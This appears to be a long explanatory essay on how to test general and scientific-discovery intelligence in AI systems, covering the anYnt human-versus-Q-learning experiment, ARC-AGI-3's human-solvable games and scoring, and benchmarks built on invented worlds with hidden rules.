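*The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) describes the anYnt research project's prototype. Each world consists of a few cells with one-way connections between them. A program chooses at random where each action leads from each cell, except for one action that always leaves the agent where it is. The designers avoided an ordinary grid because people and many animals are naturally good at finding their way around one, and a programmer could build the geometry of a grid into an AI system.

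Two objects, Good and Evil, move around the cells. The agent earns a positive reward when it lands in the same cell as Good and a negative one when it lands in the same cell as Evil. Both objects repeat the same random sequence of actions from different starting cells. They can't share a cell, so if both are about to enter the same one, only one of them, chosen at random, moves.

Suppose a world has three cells, A, B and C. Action 0 stays put, action 1 moves from A to B, B to C and C to A, and action 2 moves in the reverse direction. Good starts in A, Evil starts in B, and both repeat the action sequence 1, 1, 0. If meeting Good scores 1 and meeting Evil scores −1, an agent that moves at random meets each of them a third of the time and averages 0. An agent that always moves to the cell where it sees Good meets it only when Good stays put, which is one step in three, so it averages 0.33.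 An agent that has worked out the sequence can meet Good on every step and average 1.

The full theory would use a general programming language to generate the cells and objects, and the objects could react to the agent's actions. The prototype left out both features, along with adaptive difficulty and the option to stop at any time.

### The experiment

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, recruited 20 doctoral students, researchers and teaching staff, aged 20 to 50, from a university department. Each person played in seven worlds, ranging from 3 cells and 20 steps to 9 cells and 80 steps. Good and Evil followed a sequence whose average length equaled the number of cells. The whole test took 350 steps, or a little over 20 minutes at four seconds a step.

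Q-learning keeps a table of the estimated future reward for each action in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took slightly towards the sum of the reward it received and a discounted estimate for the best action in the new situation. The researchers tested each of 400 combinations of its two main settings in 1,000 sessions in random worlds and kept the best. Q-learning then played in the same worlds as each of the 20 people, starting afresh in every world.

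People saw the cells as coloured squares and clicked on the one they wanted to enter. Abstract symbols stood for Good and Evil, because a skull and crossbones would have revealed which one was Evil. An upward arrow in a green circle marked a positive reward and a downward arrow in a red circle a negative one. People read that the aim was to collect as many positive rewards as possible and that speed did not count, but they had to discover the roles of Good and Evil for themselves. The screen showed no running total, because seeing a good or bad score might encourage some people and discourage others.

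| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between reward and complexity | −0.257 | −0.444 |

An analysis of variance, a standard test for differences between averages, showed no significant difference between people and Q-learning (F = 0.461, p = 0.506). The number of cells had no significant effect either. The researchers estimated each world's complexity by compressing the sequence that Good and Evil followed and measuring the length of the result. People and Q-learning both earned less in more complex worlds.

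The difference between people and Q-learning was not statistically significant, but that doesn't prove they performed equally well. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.09 for Q-learning's lead. People may therefore have been slightly better or somewhat worse than Q-learning, but a large human advantage in these worlds is unlikely.

Neither people nor Q-learning did especially well. For a master's thesis on the same project, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) ran several programs for 10,000 steps in a world with eight cells. A program that went wherever it saw Good, if it could, averaged nearly 0.5. Q-learning slowly reached about 0.625, and a program that could see Good's next move reached about 0.83. These figures come from one world and a much longer run, so they aren't directly comparable with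 the scores in the experiment, but they suggest that 0.25 reflects an early stage of learning. A world with nine cells has 648 possible arrangements of Good, Evil and the agent, and Q-learning had only 80 steps to learn about them.

The people's answers to a questionnaire are consistent with this. Most said they did not understand how the worlds worked until about halfway through the test and had acted more or less at random before then. By that stage, the sequences were getting longer, and people found them hard to memorise. The colours of the cells in the interface also distracted people, who looked for a meaning in them when there was none.

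### Why people did no better

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that something was wrong with the test. They mainly blamed the universal distribution, the rule that makes simple worlds more likely. Such a rule almost never produces worlds in which an agent can build on earlier knowledge or deal with other intelligent agents.

This criticism of the theory is reasonable, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The researchers fixed the number of cells at 3 to 9 instead of drawing it at random, tied the average sequence length to that number, and ruled out objects that react to the agent. A different distribution over the same kind of world would still have produced only Good and Evil moving in cycles, so the narrow class of worlds seems at least as likely an explanation as the distribution.

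The lack of other agents may matter more. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe cite a study in which children and chimpanzees had similar skills in dealing with physical objects, but the children were better at dealing with others. Reactive agents would also make the worlds harder for Q-learning, which needs a separate table entry for every arrangement it encounters. In a world with nine cells, three extra agents multiply the number of arrangements by 729. When Insa Cabrera put three other programs into the same worlds, Q-learning's performance fell, even though those programs took none of its rewards.

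But this experiment included no people, so it can't show that they would have done better. A follow-up, *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012), also studied learning algorithms, this time cooperating and competing. The explanation would have much better support if people outperformed Q-learning in worlds with reactive agents.

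In their account of the prototype, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues add that the worlds were independent, so people had little chance to reuse what they had learned. People did carry over a general understanding of Good and Evil, whereas Q-learning started from nothing each time. This should have helped people in the later worlds, but those were also larger. Any benefit from experience may have cancelled out the extra difficulty. The experiment can't separate the two effects, though presenting the worlds in random order would have helped to do so.

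They also mention that the test's difficulty was fixed. An adaptive test would reach the right level for each test-taker sooner, but it would separate people from Q-learning only if their abilities diverged at some level. People's rewards fell less steeply with complexity than Q-learning's did, which is a slight hint of such a divergence. However, people already found the longer sequences very hard, and more complex worlds would need more steps. Extra steps would probably help Q-learning, which learns slowly but doesn't forget or get tired.

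### Correct scores without a common scale

Nothing suggests that the program miscounted rewards. People and Q-learning faced identical worlds, and an average of 0 meant chance performance for both. Success was recognized as well as in the 256-state world. But the researchers did not believe people and Q-learning were equally intelligent, and Insa Cabrera concluded that the test could not place different kinds of systems on one scale.

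The researchers rejected the result because it contradicted what they already believed. They had good grounds for that belief, although the reasoning may look circular. People can hold a conversation, plan a journey and design an intelligence test, and a table of reward estimates can do none of these. A measure of general intelligence that gives both the same score must leave out most of what people can do. The scores may still validly measure something narrower, such as how quickly an agent learns to follow a moving target in a small unfamiliar space.

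Similar average scores can also arise in different ways. A person might play at random for three worlds and well for the next four, while Q-learning improves a little within each world and retains nothing for the next. The person would probably do better in an eighth world, but the averages would not show this. The interface also affects the comparison, because Q-learning received an exact description of each situation, without colours that could distract it. Nobody knows how much the colours lowered people's scores.

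A test can work well within one group and still fail across groups. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues point out that a relatively simple program had already scored well on human IQ tests. People with high IQ scores tend to have many other abilities, so a few puzzles can indicate those abilities too, but a program written for the puzzles may have none of them.

### Whether examiner and examinee must be alike

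*Comparing humans and AI agents* attributes the failure to the choice of worlds. *Efficient Test of General Intelligence Requires Cognitive Proximity of Agents* (2025) argues that there is a deeper obstacle. It treats intelligence as general when success is spread evenly over everything an agent can sense and respond to. An examiner could measure this by sampling the agent's whole range of situations and responses afresh, but that would be very slow. A faster test is possible only if the examiner can assume that the agent is similar enough for a few results to indicate the rest. Without that similarity, the paper argues, no examiner can rank agents both accurately and efficiently.

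*Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026) restates this as a matter of degree. Evaluations become less reliable as the examiner and the agent differ more in what they sense and how they interpret it, until the examiner can no longer judge the agent's general intelligence.

The argument fits the IQ example well, but it does not apply to every test of an unfamiliar agent. If an examiner draws 400 worlds at random from a defined set, and average rewards lie between −1 and 1, the standard error of the overall average is at most 0.05. This is true whether the agent is a person, an octopus or a program that nobody understands. The examiner can therefore rely on random sampling instead of similarity, and sampling is easy when a computer generates the worlds and counts the rewards.

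The average describes performance only in that set of worlds, though, and someone has to choose the set. Similarity between examiner and agent is more useful here. Because the anYnt researchers knew what people can do, they noticed that their worlds left out social skills and accumulated knowledge. If both test-takers had been unfamiliar machines, averages of 0.237 and 0.259 would have given no reason for suspicion. But being human did not stop the researchers from designing a test that missed most human abilities. An examiner could also discover such a mistake by comparing the scores with how the agents perform elsewhere.

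An examiner that resembles the agent can also cause problems. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) notes that people have long judged intelligence through interviews, and that a more intelligent examiner may make a test more effective. However, it favors tests that adapt by a fixed, standard procedure. One reason for caution is that an examiner may end up training the agent, so the score mixes the ability the agent already had with what it could learn.

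If AI systems come to resemble each other more than they resemble people, they might examine one another better than people could. *How to measure intelligence beyond human scale* proposes scoring each system, without an outside judge, on how well its questions separate the stronger members of a group from the weaker ones. This could rank systems that no person can examine. But a question can also separate systems because of a quirk in their training, and the group's own ranking would not show whether that had happened.

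## ARC-AGI-3: admitting only worlds that people can solve

The anYnt researchers built their worlds first and found out afterwards how people did in them. The ARC Prize Foundation instead tests people before it admits a game to ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of puzzle games. At least two out of about ten members of the public must solve the game without help. This rule is based on an argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the Foundation.

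### Chollet's argument for human priors

Chollet argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because it depends so heavily on prior knowledge and practice. A programmer can write expert knowledge into a chess program, or the program can play millions of practice games. Either way, it may play superbly and still be unable to learn draughts. Chollet calls what an agent knows before it starts a task its "priors". *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on his paper, explains the term.

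Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns priors and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. Suppose two agents with the same priors become equally good at an unfamiliar game, but one needs 10 rounds and the other 10,000. The faster learner is more intelligent, at least for games of that kind.

The qualification matters because an agent that learns one kind of task quickly may learn another kind slowly. Intelligence is relative to a range of tasks, so an evaluator can compare two systems only over a range that they share. Leike and Hutter's proof that no agent beats another across all computable worlds supports this. The two systems also need similar priors, because otherwise a difference in their scores may reflect only what they knew at the start. This is one reason the near-tie between people and Q-learning was so hard to interpret.

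Chollet concludes that a test of general intelligence should state its priors and use ones that people share. He takes them from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about the basic understanding people have from very early in life. In ARC-AGI-3, these priors are that objects persist and collide, shapes have insides and symmetries, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals.

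This last step also assumes that the test compares AI with people, which makes human priors necessary. If two AI systems shared priors that no person has, an evaluator who only wanted to rank those two could use alien worlds without contradicting anything earlier in the argument. The Foundation wants the comparison with people because it defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

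### How a game gets in

Designers at the Foundation's studio made the 135 games by hand. Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo and the option of clicking on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so fast reflexes don't help. The instructions to AI models begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest only explains how to reply. The games award no points along the way, so unlike the agents in AIQ, a player can't work out the goal by following a reward.

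The designers avoid letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also test whether each game is new, using a method similar to Kolmogorov complexity. If one program can solve two games and is at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, *ARC-AGI-3* treats the games as too similar. Another program then presses keys at random for a million steps to check that nobody could get past the tutorial level by luck.

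After that, people try the game. If fewer than two of them solve it, the designers watch recordings of the attempts to see where players got stuck, then revise the game.

### Playing ls20

One of the public games is called ls20, because a descriptive name might give away the goal. The opening screen shows a floor plan with a small block on it, a box containing a simple pattern, and a similar pattern in a corner. By pressing a few keys, the player learns that the block moves and that walls stop it. A bar gets shorter with each move, and the player loses one of three lives when it runs out. When the block passes over a certain marker, the pattern in the corner rotates.

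A player who notices this may guess that the corner pattern should match the one in the box. If the player turns the corner pattern until the two match and moves the block into the box, the level ends and a new map appears. The new map is the only confirmation that the guess was right. Later levels build on the same idea, so a player who got through by accident will soon be stuck.

The software stores the position of the block and both patterns, and after each action it checks them against a win condition that the designer wrote. This check doesn't depend on what the player believes the goal is. If the condition holds, the software records the level as complete, along with the number of actions the player took. It detects success as reliably here as in the 256-state world. The Foundation also replays recorded wins and losses to make sure that the game responds the same way each time.

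### Scoring against people

An agent's score for a level depends on its number of actions, $a$, and the human baseline, $h$:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Squaring the ratio penalizes agents that try everything until something works. An agent that beats the baseline can score slightly above 100% on a level, which can make up for a slow level elsewhere, but the score for each game is capped at 100%.

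Later levels carry more weight. In ls20, which has seven levels, the last counts seven times as much as the first, and an agent that completes only the first five can score at most 15/28, or 54%.

The baseline was originally the second-best human result. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, this made luck too important, because in at least one level an unlucky early choice ruled out the shortest route. The Foundation now uses the median result among people who completed the level.

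### What the human trials found

The Foundation tested 486 people on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. The participants came from the general public and received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. Each person had one attempt at a game and about 20 minutes to finish it. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

Every game had at least two solvers, and in that sense the Foundation is right that humans can solve 100% of the games, but most people did not solve most games. Of the 342 plays of the 25 public games that ARC Prize published, only 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried the game r11l solved it, but only six of 13 solved ls20 and two of 14 solved bp35. The private games, which determine the official scores, are harder.

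To score 100%, an agent must finish every level of every game about as efficiently as the median participant who finished that level, so a typical participant would score well below 100%.

### From 0.5% to 100%

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. OpenAI found this low score puzzling because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model did badly because it could not keep its earlier reasoning. One setting retained that reasoning from move to move, and the other condensed long histories. With both on, the model solved all six levels of the public game cd82, where no leading model had got past the first.

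A harness is the software around a model that determines what it remembers and which tools it can use. The Foundation now reports results for two harnesses. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while a "provider adapter" also preserves the model's internal reasoning. The September figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal (2026), a report in *ARC Prize 2026* on the Foundation's annual results.

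| Results published | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra still scored 96.7% when it used the adapter with reasoning effort set to none.

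The standard harness treats all companies' models alike, so it is useful for comparing models with one another. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person playing ls20 remembers what they were thinking a move ago, and the adapter adds no information about the games.

Other harnesses do add such information, and they show why Chollet wanted to control for priors. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another public game, tr87, but left it at 0% on bp35. Some of the skill behind the higher score evidently came from the researchers.

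Practice can also distort scores. While solving puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly translated numbers into the colours they stood for without being given the key, probably because it had seen a lot of similar material in training. This is why the Foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and made them unlike the public ones.

The low scores at launch may also partly reflect trouble reading the grids rather than discovering the rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five public games, in which short strings replace the grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games, cleared every level of all five. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the conversion lost some of the spatial logic and public games are easier, but they suggest that the grids were part of the difficulty.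 The Foundation had argued against this explanation because Opus did well on tr87 through the same interface. But Opus was using the Duke harness, which let it analyse past screens with code, and this may have helped it read them.

### What human solvability guarantees and what it rules out

If two people independently finish a game, its rules must be consistent enough to learn, and a newcomer must be able to discover the goal from the screen. They could not plausibly have finished by luck, because every game has at least five levels after the tutorial, and random play wins each of them at most 1 time in 10,000.

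This makes low scores much easier to interpret because it rules out broken tasks like those Dong and colleagues found. If an agent fails a game that several people have solved, the problem is in the agent or in the way it connects to the game. Knowing that people can solve the game isn't enough to tell which, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results showed.

The same rule prevents the benchmark from grading abilities that people lack. If none of the ten testers can solve a game, it goes back to its designer, whether it is incoherent or just too hard for them. The scoring also gives almost no credit for solving the remaining games more efficiently than people do, although the benchmark could measure this because the Foundation has estimated the fewest actions each game requires. If a future model were far more capable than GPT-6.2 Astra, both would score 100%.

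Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Harder tasks would separate the best models again for a while. But as long as some members of the public have to solve each task, the test can't include any that none of them can solve.

### Establishing coherence without people

Evidence that a world makes sense can also come from sources other than people. The Foundation's map of a game's states can reveal a route to victory, which proves that the game can be won but not that a newcomer could discover what counts as winning. An AI agent that starts with no information and wins repeatedly proves that a newcomer could discover this.

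An agent can also show that a world has learnable rules, even if no person can follow them. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. If such a program keeps predicting new screens correctly, the rules are learnable. An evaluator could therefore admit any world that two independently developed agents had solved, though the benchmark would then be limited to what agents can solve instead of what people can solve.

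This answers the worry about coherence, but a defender of human-solvable worlds can reply that a coherent world may still be irrelevant. The 256-state world would pass all of these checks, but nobody has any use for an agent that masters it. In ls20, players rely on the same understanding of objects, obstacles and cause and effect that they use to get around a building or work an unfamiliar machine, which gives some reason to think the score reflects something people care about.

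It isn't a strong reason. People can also solve sudoku, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that the ARC-AGI benchmarks measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% was a poor guide to its ability in mathematics. The reply does shift the burden of proof, however. Someone who builds a world that no person can solve can't point to an everyday human skill, so they must show in some other way that success there predicts success at anything else.

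## ExplorationBench and other invented worlds with hidden rules

The ARC Prize Foundation keeps most of its games private so that AI systems can't practise on them. A designer can also stop a system from relying on what it already knows by inventing a world where that knowledge gives wrong answers. *ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses two such worlds to resolve a conflict in testing for discovery. The tasks must be new to the system, which might otherwise remember the answers, but the evaluator must know the answers to tell a discovery from a plausible mistake.

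Answers to mathematics and programming problems with published solutions can be checked, but AI models may have seen those solutions in their training text. A new scientific hypothesis avoids this problem, but confirming it can take years. In an invented world, the designers know the rules because they wrote them, and no AI system can have read about them beforehand.

### A programming language with a misleading manual

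The first world, AlienCode, is a small programming language with 31 hidden rules. The second, AlienLogic, is a system of formal logic with 24. Each comes with a manual describing how such a system normally works, so the manual is wrong wherever the designers changed something.

For example, a reader of the AlienCode manual would expect the command EMIT(100) to print 100, but it prints 127. The language silently alters every whole number in a program with an operation called XOR. This compares two binary numbers digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The hidden number in the comparison is 27:

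| | Binary | Decimal |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the program | 1100100 | 100 |
| Hidden number | 0011011 | 27 |
| Result of XOR | 1111111 | 127 |

Since 127 is also 100 + 27, a system that has seen only this result might conclude that the language adds 27. Trying 32 would not help, because it prints 59, which fits both theories. Trying 9 would rule out addition, because it prints 18 and addition would give 36. A system that has worked out the XOR rule can print 100 by writing 127, because a second XOR with 27 undoes the first.

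Inside a function, the hidden number is 53 instead of 27. PLUCK, which picks an item from a list, counts positions from one, although the manual gives zero. SHATTER multiplies. No command adds, so a system has to build addition from other operations. Zhang and colleagues also left some rules unchanged as red herrings.

AlienLogic changes the rules of inference. In ordinary logic, the contradictory premise "p and not p" proves any statement. One altered rule lets a proof cite each premise only once, so the proof can extract "p" or "not p" but not both, and the usual argument fails. On this task, a system gets credit only if it declines to give a proof.

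Each system starts with the manual and eight or ten worked examples, then has four rounds of experiments. In each round, it can submit up to 12 programs or proofs and see the results. After each round, the evaluator copies the conversation, removes the copy's access to the world, and asks it to list the rules it has inferred and solve 70 new tasks. The evaluator then discards the copy, so the system learns nothing from the test.

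An interpreter runs the AlienCode answers on inputs the system has not seen, and a proof checker grades AlienLogic, so neither world needs a human or AI judge. The grading is less certain only for the unprovable theorems, because the benchmark certifies that they have no proof within certain size limits, and a longer proof could exist in principle.

### What ten systems learned

Zhang and colleagues gave ten AI systems three runs in each world and ranked them by their best run. In AlienCode, no run scored above 15.7% before any experiments, but the best reached 89.0% after four rounds. Systems that had the same number of turns to think, but no feedback from the world, scored between 0.5% and 11.0%.

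This comparison slightly favours exploration, because it uses the best of three exploring runs, while the no-feedback condition had only one run per system. But picking the best run doesn't explain the gap, since nine of the ten systems averaged at least 24.8% over their three exploring runs. Thinking without feedback could even make results worse. Kimi K3 stated 16 rules correctly after the worked examples, but only one after four rounds of thinking.

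The AlienCode results for six of the systems show how much the runs varied:

| System | Best run | Worst run | Told the rules at the start | Rules stated correctly in best run (of 31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 49.0% | 85.2% | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.1% | 73.8% | 69.5% | 28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.0% | 6.2% | 79.5% | 28 |
| Kimi K3 | 79.0% | 5.7% | 53.8% | 28 |
| Hy4 preview | 63.3% | 1.4% | 28.6% | 26 |
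| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.9% | 2.4% | 39.0% | 22 |

Kimi K3's best and worst runs were 73.3 points apart, although it had stated 22 rules correctly by the end of the worst run. One task accounts for most of the difference. The task was to write a function that returns the last item in a list. PLUCK returns the last item when the position is 0, so Kimi K3 needed a number that the language would turn into 0. In the worst run it wrote 27, which would have worked in the main program. Inside a function, the language combined 27 with 53 and got 46, and the program crashed because the lists had no 46th item. In the best run, Kimi K3 wrote 53 and passed.

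A score of 5.7% does not mean the system had learned 5.7% of the world, because 69 of the 70 tasks depend on the rule about functions. Fifty-one tasks need at least one of two rules about positions in lists. GPT-5.6 Sol discovered both of these rules with a single experiment in its first round, and its score rose from 11.0% to 81.9%.

Stating a rule and using it were also different skills. Systems solved 73.4% of tasks when they had correctly stated every rule the task required, and 34.6% when they had stated a required rule wrongly. Kimi K3's best run reached 81.0% one round before it stated the rule about functions.

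Telling systems the rules at the start helps separate failure to discover the rules from failure to use them. In AlienLogic, this raised every system's score to between 95.7% and 100%, so low scores without the rules reflect a failure to discover them. In AlienCode, systems given the rules scored from 28.6% to 85.2%, so the test also measures skill at programming in a very awkward language. *Witness* (2026) reports the same comparison on grid puzzles with hidden rules. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 59.9 to 97.8 when it was given the rules, but a much smaller model gained only 2.1 points, evidently because it could not use them.

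Zhang and colleagues also conclude that systems do better when they design their own experiments. When they replayed the experiments from each system's best AlienCode run, the median score fell from 67.4% to 41.2%, even though the evidence was the same. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares the best of three runs with a single replay. When each system's score is averaged over its three runs, the median is 43.0%, so the replays did about as well as typical runs. There is stronger evidence that the experiments need to be well chosen, since experiments drawn at random from templates gave a median of 5.7%.

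The two worlds may not measure the same ability. The correlation between the systems' ranks in AlienCode and AlienLogic was 0.35, which could easily arise by chance with ten systems. However, eight of the ten scored between 73.8% and 81.0% in AlienLogic, so their order there means little. Evidence from training is slightly more encouraging. According to *Witness*, practice on hidden-rule puzzles raised a small model's scores on four other discovery benchmarks by an average of 4.1 points.

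### Predicting a world and explaining it

ExplorationBench bases its score on the tasks and treats the stated rules as extra information. Other benchmarks give more weight to explanations, on the grounds that a scientist should both predict and understand a world.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 simulated worlds with unusual physics. Some have invisible matter or extra dimensions, and in one the force between particles periodically reverses. An agent places test particles, observes their movements with some random error added, and has up to 16 rounds to find the law. It then submits an explanation in words and a program that predicts the movements. A language model grades the explanation against a rubric written by people for that world.

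To pass a world, an agent needs a prediction error below 10% of the natural variation and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Of 11 models, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 26.4% of worlds on one attempt and 50% within five. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but Opus had the highest average explanation score, at 0.61 to GPT-5.5's 0.59. Wiemann and colleagues take this as evidence that better prediction does not always come with better understanding. However, each score has a standard error of 0.03, so the gap is too small to show that Opus explains better.

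In the world where the force reverses, Opus succeeded in one run by following the particles for a long time. In another run, it saw what looked like a steady attraction, took more measurements over even shorter periods, and submitted the wrong law. The extra measurements could not reveal the mistake because the change in the force is undetectable over such short periods.

Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, measured the gap more directly with a benchmark called Synthetic Universes. It pairs familiar physical laws with slightly altered twins. In the altered version of gravity, for example, the force falls with distance to the power of 2.3 instead of 2. One test runs the agent's law on new data, and a separate test compares its form with the true law. In 20 trials in altered worlds, 8 answers predicted well and 5 recovered the mechanism, but only 2 did both:

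| | Recovered the mechanism | Missed the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted well | 2 | 6 |
| Predicted badly | 3 | 7 |

The other two answers were in a form that the grading software could not read.

In the world with altered drag, the force that slows a moving object, all five answers predicted well but only one had the right law. In one of these trials, the agent estimated the exponent at about 1.54, close to the true value of 1.6. It submitted the familiar value of 1 because that was simpler, and still passed with errors of 2.3% and 8.4%. Drag brings objects to rest under either law, so their paths become similar. With altered gravity, by contrast, four of five answers had roughly the right exponent but only one predicted well, probably because small errors build up over many orbits.

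In this study, Chauhan had attempted only 23 of 60 planned trials, and one of them crashed. All 23 used the same AI agent, and only two took place in familiar worlds, so the results cannot show whether knowing the real law makes an altered one harder to find. Rates based on 20 trials are also very imprecise. But a few clear cases are enough to show that an answer can pass either test and fail the other.

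In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the same issue on a larger scale with large language models (LLMs). Their SciLaws-Parallel adds or changes terms in 118 published scientific laws and scores models only on whether they recover the new structure. GPT-6 scored highest, with 72.46 out of 100. But a model that just reproduces the published law gets half marks, so part of that score may come from memory.

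Huang and colleagues also asked models to fit formulas to real data on the same 118 problems. Models that were better at fitting tended to be better at recovering structure, with a correlation of 0.83 across models. But within GPT-6, the correlation across problems was only 0.06, so how well it fit the data on a problem barely predicted whether it would recover the altered law. This is weaker evidence than a mismatch within a single world would be, because the two scores come from different tasks.

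### Who grades the explanation

A program can easily grade predictions, but grading a written explanation requires deciding whether it means the same as the true rule. In one DiscoverPhysics world, the model Qwen3.5 described an ordinary inverse-square attraction. Its law predicted the test particles almost perfectly, but the judge gave the explanation only 0.5 because it did not mention a "fractional Laplacian", an unusual mathematical operator that determines how the force spreads through space.

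Qwen3.5 may have deserved a higher score. In two dimensions, a fractional Laplacian of order one half produces exactly an inverse-square force with a strength of 1/(2π), or about 0.16, which was also the model's estimate. If the world was built with that order, the model found the right law and lost half the marks for describing it in different terms.

AI judges can be reasonably reliable when experts are available to check them. Huang and colleagues compared their structure judge with five domain experts on 135 answers and found that it agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. In *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) had AI models count the correct rules in each submitted theory, and people checked many of the counts. Their scoring does not penalise false rules, so a system that submits three correct rules and two invented ones scores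 the same as a system that submits only the three correct rules.

Writing the rules in a formal language can remove the need for a judge. In *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), players try to work out a hidden rule about arrangements of objects, and they win only if their final rule is logically equivalent to the true one. This test is exact, but it works only when the rules are simple enough for a program to prove that two of them are equivalent.

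### Worlds that a program writes

People designed every world in DiscoverPhysics by hand, and adding another means inventing new physics and writing a new rubric. *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) avoids both jobs by generating worlds with a program and scoring only predictions. Its test used 80 worlds in 20 subject areas, including ecology, mechanics and chemical reactions. An agent has a limited budget for experiments and writes its theory as a short program. Standard software then estimates the theory's constants.

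The hidden tests use conditions outside the range the agent could normally explore, interventions it may have been unable to buy, and much longer runs, which make them harder to pass with a wrong theory. After a DeepSeek model revised its theory of one ecology world, the error on its own experiments fell by 76%, but the error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. The revised equations let a population grow without limit under conditions the model's experiments had never reached.

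Unsatz can also show that a world is solvable without first finding someone who can solve it. A procedure that is given the true program runs experiments within the budget, estimates the constants and is tested on the hidden tests. If the true program fails, Ji and colleagues reject the world. This rules out worlds where the evidence is too poor for even the right program to succeed, but it does not establish that an agent could think of that program.

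GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. Across all the agents, 230 final programs passed the hidden tests, and 224 of these differed from the true program in their terms. Some may be equivalent to it in another form, but others are not, so passing even demanding prediction tests does not show that a program has the right mechanism. In one ecology world, GPT-6 Astra passed with a program that was wrong about which population used up which resource.

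*Alien Biology* proposes much larger worlds. A program would learn general patterns from life on Earth, such as chemical cycles that keep a body stable, and use them to generate unfamiliar organisms with invented names. Designers could vary the number of parts, how they interact and how many levels lie between molecules and ecosystems. Tasks such as curing a disease would require anywhere from minutes to years of human effort. Hidden code would run the world and calculate the score, but someone would still have to define what counts as healthy for an organism nobody has seen.

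### Unfamiliar or beyond understanding

Humans can understand the rules of AlienCode, strange as they are. The XOR rule takes a paragraph to explain, and a programmer with a correct list of all 31 rules could write working programs and find the mistake in Kimi K3's. Programs in Unsatz can have at most 16 fitted constants, so a person could understand those worlds too.

People can also discover counterintuitive rules for themselves. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has 20 text games with hidden rules, including one where stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. The best human players reached an average peak score of 84.3, compared with 80.1 for the best AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5. Picking the top players favours people, and their average over all attempts was lower than Opus's (53.5 against 61.0), but people could clearly learn to play the games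 well.

People can read a world's rules and still miss some of their consequences. Chauhan designed one family of altered worlds, called Conservation, to test whether agents could find an unusual conserved quantity. Several agents instead found a simple quantity that was almost perfectly conserved. Chauhan had written the rules but overlooked this consequence, which defeated the purpose of the test.

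Length is also a poor guide to whether people can understand a world. Legg and Veness found many programs of only 30 symbols incomprehensible. A dictionary is far longer, but a reader can understand each entry separately. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) treats lines of code as only a rough indication of a world's complexity.

### Rules too long for anyone to read

Suppose a program generated a version of AlienCode with a million interacting rules. The interpreter would still run every answer and compare the output with the correct one, so evaluators could recognize success as reliably as before. They could also still compare systems with and without feedback. They could even give a system the full rules at the start, as Zhang and colleagues did, and would not need to read them first.

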